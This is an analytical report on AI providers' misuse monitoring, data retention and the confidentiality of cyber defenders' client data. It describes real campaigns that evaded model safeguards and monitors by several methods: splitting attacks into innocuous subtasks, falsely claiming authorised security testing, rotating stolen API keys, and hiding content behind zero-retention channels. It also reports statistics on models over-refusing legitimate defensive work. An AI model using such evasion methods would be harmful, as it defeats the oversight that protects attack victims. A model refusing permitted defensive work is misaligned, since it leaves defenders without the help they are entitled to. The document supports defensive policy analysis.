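# AI misuse monitoring and the confidentiality of cyber defenders' client data

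## What defenders send to AI models and why monitoring it causes a conflict

Misuse monitoring is how AI providers look for harmful use of their models, using software and sometimes human reviewers. A provider is the company that runs the model, either its developer or a cloud company acting on the developer's behalf. Cyberattacks are a main concern, because a model that can find and fix faults in software can also help a criminal exploit them. Defenders, the people and firms that do authorised security work, use the same models to take malware apart, search logs and reconstruct break-ins. Much of what they upload is client data that they have promised to keep confidential. A provider that keeps usage records to catch attackers may therefore hold data that a defender had no right to let it keep.

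An incident in July 2026 showed that AI models are useful to defenders and that defensive work easily triggers the models' safeguards. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events and finished in hours what would usually take days. They had first tried frontier models, the most capable on the market, through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own machines, so no attacker data or credentials left the company. Hugging Face was protecting its own secrets, whereas an incident-response firm, which clients hire to investigate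 and contain a breach, handles its clients' secrets.

### A hospital, its lawyers and three requests

In a hypothetical case, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key) spreads through a hospital's network overnight. The hospital calls its outside lawyers, who expect patients to sue and regulators to ask questions. The lawyers hire an incident-response firm. Over the next two days, the firm's analyst gives a frontier model a copy of the malware, log extracts containing patients' names, and draft notes for the lawyers on the root cause of the breach.

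Although criminals write the malware, it can contain the victim's confidential data, because attackers can build what they have already stolen into the file. *Uncovering Qilin attack methods exposed through multiple cases*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a ransomware sample with the victim's domain, username and password in its configuration. Cortes (2022), in *BlackCat ransomware*, found stolen credentials in the configuration of an older family, along with a ransom note that named the victim. The hospital's file likewise contains the hospital's internal hostnames (the names of machines on its network) and stolen passwords. Anyone who reads them learns who the victim is, perhaps before the hospital has told its patients, and can log in to any system whose password staff have not yet changed.

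The analyst asks the model how the file spreads and how it disables backups. A criminal with a half-working copy would ask much the same. Anthropic's published category lists for the automated filters on its Claude Fable 5 model class reverse engineering malware as benign and modifying or debugging it as prohibited. An analyst can cross that line without noticing. The BlackCat samples that Cortes examined would not run without an access token, a check aimed at automated test environments. Any token worked, but an analyst who meets a stricter check may have to alter the file to watch it run, and a request for help with that looks like a request to modify malware.

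The log extracts show which accounts opened which files, and some file names pair a patient's name with a hospital department. This confidential information belongs to the patients. The hospital keeps it for them, and the firm has it only for the length of the job. Unlike a password, which staff can replace in minutes, a diagnosis can't be changed after it leaks, and the patient may face blackmail or trouble with an employer. The analyst wants to know which records the intruders reached, and a thief sorting through stolen files would want the same information.

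How often log work sets off safeguards probably depends on what is in the logs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Counting vague answers as refusals, the models, all from 2024, refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests, 18.9% of incident-response requests and no log-analysis requests. Those rates are now out of date, but the explanation offered for the gap, that log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks, is still useful. Hugging Face's logs were full of attack commands, and the hospital's would be too.

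The draft notes are legally the most delicate of the three items. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications made for legal advice out of evidence. Work-product protection is a separate US rule that covers material prepared because of expected litigation. A client can waive either one, usually by disclosing the material to an outsider, although the two rules differ on which disclosures count. Courts have disagreed about when breach investigations qualify for these protections. If the notes do qualify, the privilege belongs to the hospital, and the lawyers and the firm must protect it. A draft might say, for example, that remote access had lacked a second login step since March. The analyst may find by Friday that this is wrong, but the patients' lawyers could still present it as an admission. The notes would also help an attacker if they describe weaknesses that the hospital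 has not yet fixed.

To write them, the analyst asks about the flaw that let the attackers in, then about remote access, then about why the hospital's security tools raised no alerts. Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters nearly the same sequence as an example of a risk that is visible only across conversations. According to Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, she described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

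### Why saying "I am authorised" does not help

The wording of a request often doesn't show its purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be legitimate testing or the first step of a breach. The difference depends on who is asking and with whose permission. An analyst could state both, but in the conversations that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to drop the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that attackers pose as security researchers so often that models learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. That would be reasonable, since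 anyone can claim to be authorised.

Providers have responded by checking identity outside the conversation. Under trusted access, defenders who pass identity checks and accept the provider's conditions get fewer refusals on cyber tasks. The entry tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers incident response and malware analysis. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, covers both on some OpenAI models.

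Neither scheme settles who may keep the hospital's data. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme unless they have an exemption, and it words that exemption for internal use, meaning work on an organisation's own systems. The hospital job is work for a client, which needs a separate approval. OpenAI also treats trusted access and data retention separately, so approval for one does not bring the other. The analyst may therefore get better answers while the provider keeps the same data as before.

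### Four things that can happen to a prompt

When the analyst sends the text, the provider's computers process it, holding it for as long as they need to produce an answer. The provider may also store a copy. Software may then analyze that copy, alone or together with other requests, and a person may then read it. People often call all four events "monitoring", but each can happen without the next.

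Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither prompts nor outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) names one exception, images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting. Software can still check a request while the provider is processing it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR agreements, so a finding about a request can remain after the request itself is gone.

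At the other end, all four events are possible. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require temporary storage for what it calls covered models, even for most customers who had ZDR. These are models capable enough to fall under a special retention rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes software that looks for patterns across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags activity as possible misuse. A flag can also keep the text past its normal deletion date.

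For most customers, this makes it unlikely that a person will read their data. The incident-response firm has less reason to be reassured, because the hospital's material contains the kind of content that triggers flags. A firm that uploads ransomware every week can't judge its risk from an average across all customers.

The law attaches different consequences to each event, in outline as follows.

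| Event | The firm's contract with its client | Privilege and work product | Data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | May count as passing material to a subcontractor, which can require the client's consent | Raises the question whether the provider is an outsider or closer to a tool | Applies at once, even if the provider keeps nothing |
| Storing | May break a promise to delete material or keep it in a named place | Creates a copy that an opponent can ask a court to order the provider to produce | Brings limits on storage time and duties to secure the copy |
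| Software reading the copy | May break a clause that restricts use to the client's own matter | Unsettled, since no person has learned the secret | Raises the question of whose purpose the scan serves |
| A person reading the copy | The plainest breach of confidentiality, unless the client agreed to it | Looks most like disclosure to an outsider | Calls for limits on who may look, and a record of who did |

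Purpose matters most in Europe, where EU data law distinguishes a controller, which decides why personal data is used, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A provider is normally a processor when it answers the analyst's question, but if it also scans the same logs to protect strangers from attack, it is arguably pursuing its own aim and may become a controller for that scanning. In the United States, the patient names mean that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, applies. It generally requires a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital to have a contract called a business associate agreement.

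An arrangement that passes one test can therefore still fail another. If a provider stores the hospital's logs for a month and nobody opens them, the lawyers have a decent argument that the privilege survives, but the firm may still have broken a promise to keep client files on its own servers. Zero data retention would remove the stored copy, but it would not settle whether the hospital ever agreed to the AI provider's involvement.

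### What the provider owes to strangers and the defender to its client

The provider has a duty to people who have no contract with it. If criminals are using a commercial model to prepare an attack on a second hospital, that hospital cannot know, and the provider may be the only party outside the gang with evidence of it. The security company Sophos, in its *AI Security Report 2026*, described a ransomware operator who was already using AI agents to quickly refine ways around security software, work that would have taken a human developer weeks. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it at once is not enough.

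A blanket exemption from monitoring for defenders would be a poor answer. Sophos also found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and Anthropic reports misuse through credentials stolen from business customers. A key stolen from an incident-response firm with trusted access would be worth more than most, because its holder would meet fewer refusals. If the provider had agreed not to monitor that firm's account, it would not be monitoring the thief either. In a risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic said it expected mandatory retention to be unpopular and to endanger its business, but called it essential. Its willingness to accept that commercial risk is some evidence of sincerity, but does not prove that the provider itself must hold the records. OpenAI was by then testing a design in which it would not be able to read them.

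The defender has a duty to a client in no position to bargain. The hospital gives the firm access to everything during a crisis, and its patients chose neither the firm nor the AI provider. The investigation also depends on the hospital's engineers being candid. If they suspect that their account of a missed update will end up in an outside company's log, they have a reason to say less, and cautious lawyers may tell the analyst to write less down. Some of the damage is permanent, because deleting a log does not restore legal privilege once a court has held that it was waived.

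Stored prompts are also a target for attackers. Sophos saw criminals claim on underground forums that attacks may capture AI prompts and outputs. Such claims are weak evidence, but breach details from many victims in one place would be worth stealing. OpenAI acknowledges that, for many organisations, retention requirements conflict with security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve. Anthropic lists privileged legal material among the kinds of information subject to strict rules on who may view it.

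The firm also owes the hospital fast and competent work, which is harder to deliver without the strongest models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company in the middle of an incident cannot have its tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged". Hugging Face's business is built on open models and gains from this argument, but the complaint matches what happened to its own responders.

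The two duties can conflict even when both sides act in good faith. To clear a flag on the analyst's account, a reviewer would want to know who the client is, what happened and who authorised the work, all of which the hospital needs kept secret. Under the design OpenAI is testing, customers decide whether to share information when they appeal or want to show that their activity was legitimate. Before sharing any, the analyst would have to ask the hospital's lawyers whether doing so could waive the privilege.

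## How providers detect misuse and why they want records across requests

Providers flag possible misuse late in a sequence of checks. The early checks need the text of a request only while the model is answering it. The later checks need a record kept after the model has answered, and providers and defenders disagree largely about how much client material that record has to contain.

### From one request to a suspended account

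Providers run some checks before a user types anything. In October 2024, a North Korean group that hides malware in fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and another security company had already reported. Checks like this require no client material because they rely on metadata, meaning facts about an account or connection, such as its address and active hours, rather than what the user wrote.

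A classifier (software that sorts text into categories) examines each request while the provider is processing it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks prohibited activity such as ransomware development or mass data theft at this point. It routes riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through its verification programme. The classifier needs the full text of the request only briefly.

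Reviewing a request after the model has answered it cannot undo the help the model gave, and attacks can be quick. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needs a week of traffic to detect a pattern would have been too slow to help that victim.

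The classifier's result is much smaller than the text. OpenAI describes a signal consisting of a category and a severity, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention to enforce its usage policy. A provider could store such scores for months without storing any of the hospital's logs. But the scores alone can reveal confidential information, since a burst of high-severity malware results on an incident-response firm's account over one weekend suggests that one of its clients is under attack.

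A score also shows only what the classifier checked for before the text was deleted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own report, describes a period from May 2025 to April 2026 when traffic from outside workers who give feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so about 133 million exchanges had no scores. Anthropic could check them later only because it still had the transcripts. It ran a newer model over them, which flagged 62 exchanges that were not part of deliberate testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

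Cross-request monitoring compares many requests over time or across accounts, and the records it requires depend on the type of misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Detecting this requires keeping enough of each prompt to recognize the similarity. Linking accounts that belong to one group may not require any text, and Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of fake accounts that resell access to its models. The difficult case is a campaign whose steps all look like ordinary technical work. The link between them may be the target's name, which appears only in the text.

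A flag produced by the comparison need not contain any text from the conversation. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that alerts in Anthropic's system of customer-held logs contain neither prompts nor responses. But someone still has to decide whether the flag is right, and a label such as "malware, high severity" fits both a criminal writing ransomware and an analyst taking it apart.

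Human review exists to make that decision. Anthropic argues that reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. To do either, a reviewer needs the conversation or an explanation from the customer. The full text is more useful at this stage than at any earlier one except live screening. Reading it at this stage also does the most harm to the hospital, because a stranger may now see patients' names or draft findings.

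A provider can suspend an account with only the account identifier. To report an attack and warn the victim, it also needs the victim's name, which is usually in the prompts. Both steps can do harm if the account was flagged by mistake. A suspended analyst loses access to the model in the middle of an incident, and a report to the authorities could reveal a hospital's breach before the hospital has announced it.

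### Three campaigns and how Anthropic found them

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of this process. The most relevant cases here are an extortion campaign from its 2025 threat report, an espionage campaign described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and an operation from its September 2026 report that combined espionage with a search for new software flaws.

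| Campaign | Targets | Duration | How Anthropic noticed it | Was stored text needed to detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services | All 17 within about a month | Investigators went looking ("ad hoc threat hunting") | Probably, though Anthropic does not say what data they searched |
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins | Start not given; detected in mid-September 2025 | The attack's sustained nature triggered detection | Unclear; activity data may have been enough |
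| Espionage and flaw-hunting, disclosed September 2026 | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

In the extortion case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having its model write and run software, to break into networks and steal data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic mentions in passing that it found this campaign through ad hoc threat hunting. When describing a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, it says it found that actor by this method, like "the first case", and the first case in the report is the extortion.

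This case is weaker evidence for cross-request monitoring than it looks. The criminal had written a configuration file that gave the model standing context for every interaction. In it, the criminal claimed that the work was security testing under official support contracts, but also included attack methods and rules for choosing victims. Individual requests therefore contained much of the plan. Anthropic responded by building a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method, so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour. That suggests the existing checks missed signs of misuse within individual requests, and that the main problem wasn't a lack of access to earlier ones. Stored text probably still helped, since investigators can't search deleted conversations.

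The espionage campaign is better evidence. Its operators, whom Anthropic identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group, claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The software kept track of the whole attack, so the model could carry out a step without the context that showed its purpose. A classifier checking one request at a time would have lacked that context too.

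Anthropic reports that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This supports keeping some record across requests, but not necessarily their text. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and a provider can count requests without reading them. Speed alone would be a poor signal, since ordinary coding agents also work faster than any person, but speed combined with a series of middling classifier scores might have been enough to detect the attack.

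During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It probably could not have worked out who the 30 or so targets were, or which of them the group had breached, without reading what the attackers sent and received.

In the operation disclosed in September 2026, a lead AI agent divided the work among many others. The Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates, breached an education-technology company and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Between sessions they saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that the agents could resume their work. Pogorelec cites the case while explaining why screening requests one at a time is not enough.

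The case is a reasonable illustration, but Anthropic does not credit cross-request monitoring with the discovery. The saved notes may even have made single requests more revealing, because an agent that resumes a campaign by loading its notes sends them to the model. One request may then contain a list of victims and their passwords. Attackers can avoid this by keeping the plan in separate software, as the 2025 espionage group did, but they then have to build and run that software.

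In the two 2025 cases, detection came after the attackers had targeted 17 organisations in one and about 30 in the other. Cross-request monitoring at best limited those campaigns. It is useful because it can stop further intrusions and warn organisations that don't yet know they were attacked.

### When the attacker has a vetted customer's key

Identity checks are less useful when attackers take over the accounts of customers who passed them. Most business customers access a model through an API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software and determines who is billed. Anthropic says suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026 a lone hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against 42 targets, including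 political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. Another group's tools automatically switched to a victim's key once they had obtained it. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

A stolen key gives the thief free computing and hides their identity, because the provider's records attribute the attack to the key's owner. The hacktivist's software rotated requests among several keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. That weakens the obvious metadata checks, such as looking for a sudden jump in volume, but the text of the requests can still reveal misuse. If a retailer's account has been used for a year to write product descriptions and is then used to ask how to extract passwords from a server, someone is probably misusing it.

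That second chance mostly disappears when the stolen key belongs to an incident-response firm. The firm's account is already full of questions about extracting passwords from servers, because its clients' attackers have been doing that. The provider would have to notice that the thief's targets are not the firm's clients, but it has no list of those clients. A manager at the firm who saw activity involving a French retail chain would know within a minute whether the chain was a client, while a provider's reviewer could read the whole conversation and still be unsure. The customer may therefore be a better judge than the provider of a flag about a stolen key, as long as the thief does not also control the mailbox that receives the flag.

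The most direct claim that records across requests helped detect misuse comes from the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. According to the commentary, the company has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, data and staff, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. If that is accurate, the kind of monitoring that others object to has helped protect some customers. However, the commentary gives no figure more exact than "several", and looking across requests could mean comparing transcripts, scores or connection records.

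### Why most flags on defenders are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its system detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. All the figures in this example are invented, to show how the arithmetic works:

- True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
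- Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%

A reviewer would open about 106 flagged sessions for each real attack, and five attacks would raise no flag. Most flags would be false even though the detector is fairly accurate, because harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. At that ratio, a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more flags than a high success rate on malicious ones.

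Suppose 10,000 sessions come from defenders, and one of them is malicious. The proportion of attackers is the same as before, but the false-alarm rate is 30% because defenders send real malware and attack commands. The system raises about 3,000 false flags (9,999 × 0.30) for at most one real case. If these sessions are part of the original million, defenders account for 1% of the traffic and about 30% of the false flags.

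Real rates may be much lower, particularly if a provider adjusts its thresholds for accounts it has verified. But a rate of 30% is not far-fetched, since it is close to the refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found for malware analysis, although a model's refusal is not the same as a monitor's flag.

Checking the 3,000 defender flags at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, and reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading about breaches at hospitals, banks and other clients whose security firms had done nothing wrong. If the provider opened a random tenth of the flags instead, reviewers would read 300 sessions and have at most a one-in-ten chance of seeing the real case of misuse. Sorting flags by severity would work better than random selection for most customers, but the most alarming defender sessions are likely to be about the worst real incidents.

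Comparing requests over time should help clear most users, because accidental flags rarely repeat, but it can single out incident-response firms, whose work sets off false alarms every week. Suppose the provider sends an account to a reviewer only if at least five of its 20 sessions in a month raise flags. An ordinary user with a 1% false-alarm rate will almost never reach five. A defender with a 30% rate will average six flagged sessions a month and, if the errors are independent of one another, will reach five in about three months out of four.

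A longer record can also count in a defender's favour. The analyst's conversations over a whole engagement would include the hospital's instructions, questions about restoring backups and a draft report addressed to lawyers, none of which an attacker is likely to need. A reviewer who saw all of it could clear the analyst with more confidence than one who saw only a single exchange about disabling backups. But the provider would have to read more of the hospital's confidential information, including legally privileged material.

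### Does detection need the stored text?

Anthropic's argument against discarding each exchange immediately is sound as a case for keeping records across requests, because no system can connect a question asked on Monday with one asked on Thursday if it has no record of the first. OpenAI made a similar point before the dispute over retention began. In a report quoted by Gizmodo in 2025, the company said it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

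A provider could reduce each request to a short record of its category, severity, time and account, delete the text, and compare these records instead of full transcripts. Some published evidence favours this approach. Metadata was enough to stop the North Korean accounts. Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, which it describes as an automated, privacy-preserving analysis tool. Such a tool must process conversations at some point, but the case suggests that a search can begin without an employee browsing through them.

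The study by Guru and colleagues gives reason to doubt that simple scores would be enough. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The 2025 espionage group scored 100, but it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

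The espionage group stood out because its software chained the steps together and let the model act on the results. A system that only counted categories would not have distinguished the most dangerous actor in the study from dozens of lesser ones. A better record might include the order of the steps, their speed, and whether the model was running commands itself or only giving advice. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing detection signals for this kind of behaviour, such as multistep autonomous execution. Their findings do not rule out calculating such signals while the text is available and then deleting the text.

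A more useful record also reveals more about the client. OpenAI's Aleah Houze described to Axios two conversations, one about a company's weakness and one about its defences. Records that named the company would connect these conversations, while two that read "security question, low severity" would not. For the hospital, though, its name next to the word "vulnerability" is already a leak. A derived record can contain too little to catch an attacker who works slowly, or enough to summarise the client's breach, and it is not obvious that any level of detail avoids both problems.

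Full text has some uses that scores cannot replace. A provider that builds a new classifier after an attack, as Anthropic did after the extortion case, can run it over old conversations only if it still has them. Anthropic's 30-day rule for covered models limits this benefit, since it would have preserved only the last month of traffic from the eleven-month classifier failure. Investigators can also use the text to identify victims, and reviewers can use it to clear innocent customers, although those customers could supply the text themselves when needed.

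OpenAI had a commercial reason to argue that nobody needs to keep the text, yet its Private Safety Processing still works on stored customer content and changes only who holds it and who can read it. That is some evidence that scores alone do not satisfy either company, though the reason may also be that storing everything is easier to build. When OpenAI announced the design in August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until the promised white paper appeared, no outsider could check whether the system really traced patterns without staff reading the conversations.

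An experiment could settle much of this by running two detectors over the same traffic, one with the full text and one with derived records only, and counting the attacks each missed and the innocent customers each flagged. The 832 accounts can't replace that experiment, because Anthropic had already caught every one of them and the researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. The sample can't be used to estimate how many attackers escaped or how many defenders came under suspicion. Verizon published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, which brought them to more readers but did not test them.

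Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own successes, and Anthropic had a retention rule to defend. Its 2026 threat report describes one case that bears directly on zero data retention. A platform gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Anthropic's models and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and its users continued to reach the models through partners with zero retention. People with something to hide evidently value zero retention. But Anthropic uncovered the platform largely through live screening and a mistake by the developers. The investigation began when a live classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the developers had also been using accounts outside the zero-retention channel.

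The cyber cases in that report are also limited as evidence for Anthropic's special retention rule, because they all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The rule applies to the Fable and Mythos models, on which the company found no malicious cyber activity. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on those models. It can fairly argue that the same campaign would do more damage with a more capable model, but that is a forecast, though perhaps a good one. The campaigns support keeping some record across requests and having the text available when a serious flag needs investigating, but they are much weaker evidence that a provider must hold every defender's full text in advance.

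## What each provider keeps, for how long, and who can read it

Anthropic and OpenAI store full text by default. A firm that sends prompts through either company's API, which lets the firm's own software call a model, should expect a copy to exist for up to 30 days. Whether the copy lasts longer and who may open it depend on the model, the features the analyst uses, any cloud company through which the firm reaches the model, and any exemption the firm has obtained.

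### The default rules

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days for most of its models. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If the hospital's analyst sent the ransomware sample on December 1, 2026, Anthropic would normally delete its copy by December 31. If its classifiers flagged the conversation, it could keep the text until December 2028 and the scores until December 2033.

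In its technical documentation, *API and data retention*, Anthropic says that by default it does not retain conversation content unless the customer uses a covered model or a feature that needs storage. This is compatible with deletion "within 30 days", because 30 days is a maximum. But Anthropic labels the ordinary setting in its console as 30-day retention, so a firm should not promise a client that text is deleted immediately.

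OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API. OpenAI says these logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm, and it gives no maximum for this exception. Anthropic's two-year figure is not a firm limit either, because the company reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs to combat violations. Neither company therefore commits to a date by which it will have deleted a flagged prompt.

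Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service and sets its own rules there, which it describes in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In December 2026, the main rules for business customers were as follows.

| | Claude from Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default storage | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for covered models | All traffic, up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
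| Flagged text | Up to 2 years, or longer if enforcement requires it | No longer period stated | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years after a flag | No period stated | In the same logs as the text |
| Who may read stored text | For covered models, a small set of approved reviewers | AWS reviewers, but not Anthropic | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has an exemption |
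| Record of each access | For covered models, a log that reviewers cannot alter | Not stated | Not stated |
| What ZDR still lets the company keep | Classifier results, flagged text and anything the law requires | Images that may show child sexual abuse | The same images and, apparently, classifier results |

According to Anthropic, eligible organisations can add audit logs that show them whether anyone at Anthropic has opened their stored data, and can encrypt that data with their own keys. Without these logs, the firm would have to ask Anthropic if the hospital wanted to know whether anyone there had opened its file.

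### What zero data retention leaves out

Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of flagged sessions for up to two years, even under ZDR. The ransomware sample is more likely to get a session flagged than anything else the analyst sends, so ZDR protects it least reliably.

OpenAI makes no such exception for text. According to OpenAI, its staff do not get access to a ZDR customer's content even when an automated system flags it. The company also offers a weaker exemption called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both take prompts and responses out of the abuse logs, but only ZDR also turns off storage in OpenAI's main text interfaces. One of these interfaces, the Responses API, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. A firm that has Modified Abuse Monitoring and keeps that default will still have a month of client material on OpenAI's servers.

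OpenAI can also withdraw both exemptions from a particular customer for a given model, as long as it gives the customer written notice in advance. Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), it then stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI may use Safety Retention instead only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe-risk activity. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag as a possible violation.

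This qualifies OpenAI's public promise in August to continue offering ZDR, because OpenAI can offer ZDR in general without guaranteeing it to a given firm. A security firm with alarming traffic is more likely than a bank to be placed under Safety Retention. However, the notice requirement gives the firm time to stop using the model before submitting the hospital's next file.

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover some features. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It keeps the results of batch jobs for 29 days, and keeps data for up to 30 days in the containers where its models run code. OpenAI also keeps uploaded files, and the searchable indexes built from them, until someone deletes them. An analyst would be likely to use these features to examine a large log archive or a suspicious script.

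Anthropic lets customers with zero data retention (ZDR) use features that store data, and treats each use as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. Its separate configuration for health data generally rejects such requests with an error. Under ZDR, an analyst can therefore mistakenly create a copy that the firm has told the hospital will not exist, unless the firm first blocks those features in its own systems.

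Even when ZDR fully covers a request, OpenAI may keep an encrypted numerical form of the prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to avoid repeating work on long prompts.

### The June 2026 rule and the reaction to it

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, for a small vetted group. It required 30-day data retention for both models on every platform. Among business customers, the rule affected only those who had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), often because they handled other people's confidential information.

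Forrester, a research firm that advises large companies, told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that using these models voided a zero-retention agreement for that traffic and that there was no opt-out. That was correct at the time, but an administrator has to turn retention on and accept the terms before a workspace can use a covered model. Until then, Anthropic's API rejects the workspace's requests to that model. Zero retention still applies to other workspaces and to all models outside the rule, so a firm could keep its promise to clients by giving up the strongest model.

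Anthropic's main reason for retaining data was that some attacks show up only across many requests. According to Forrester, it also wanted to find new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and reduce false positives. Defenders would benefit most from fewer false positives, but Anthropic has not published figures showing that retention reduced them. It has said that it does not train on business data without explicit permission. That addresses a common suspicion, but not the complaint of a firm that promised its clients it would give their data to nobody.

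The rule has since expanded to cover more models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six, including two added on August 31, 2026 and two on November 9, 2026. It describes 30 days as the minimum retention period, while other Anthropic pages give a flat 30 days. A firm whose client contract limits storage to 30 days would have no margin.

Within a day of the change, Microsoft, a large customer, reportedly restricted its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the new terms. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) attributed this to a report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, and added that the concern was about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft competes with Anthropic in some products, but it also sells Claude through its cloud, so it had a commercial reason to find the terms acceptable.

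Anthropic later reported feedback from more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The companies generally accepted the security argument, but many could not easily use models that required data retention. Adding another company that holds their data meant notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. They also had internal rules on storage and audit, and they wanted their own cleared staff to review any flag. This account comes from the company that made the rule and from customers who helped it design a replacement, so it probably understates the annoyance. Notification is a bigger problem for an incident-response firm than for a bank, because some of the clients it would have to notify are in the middle of a breach.

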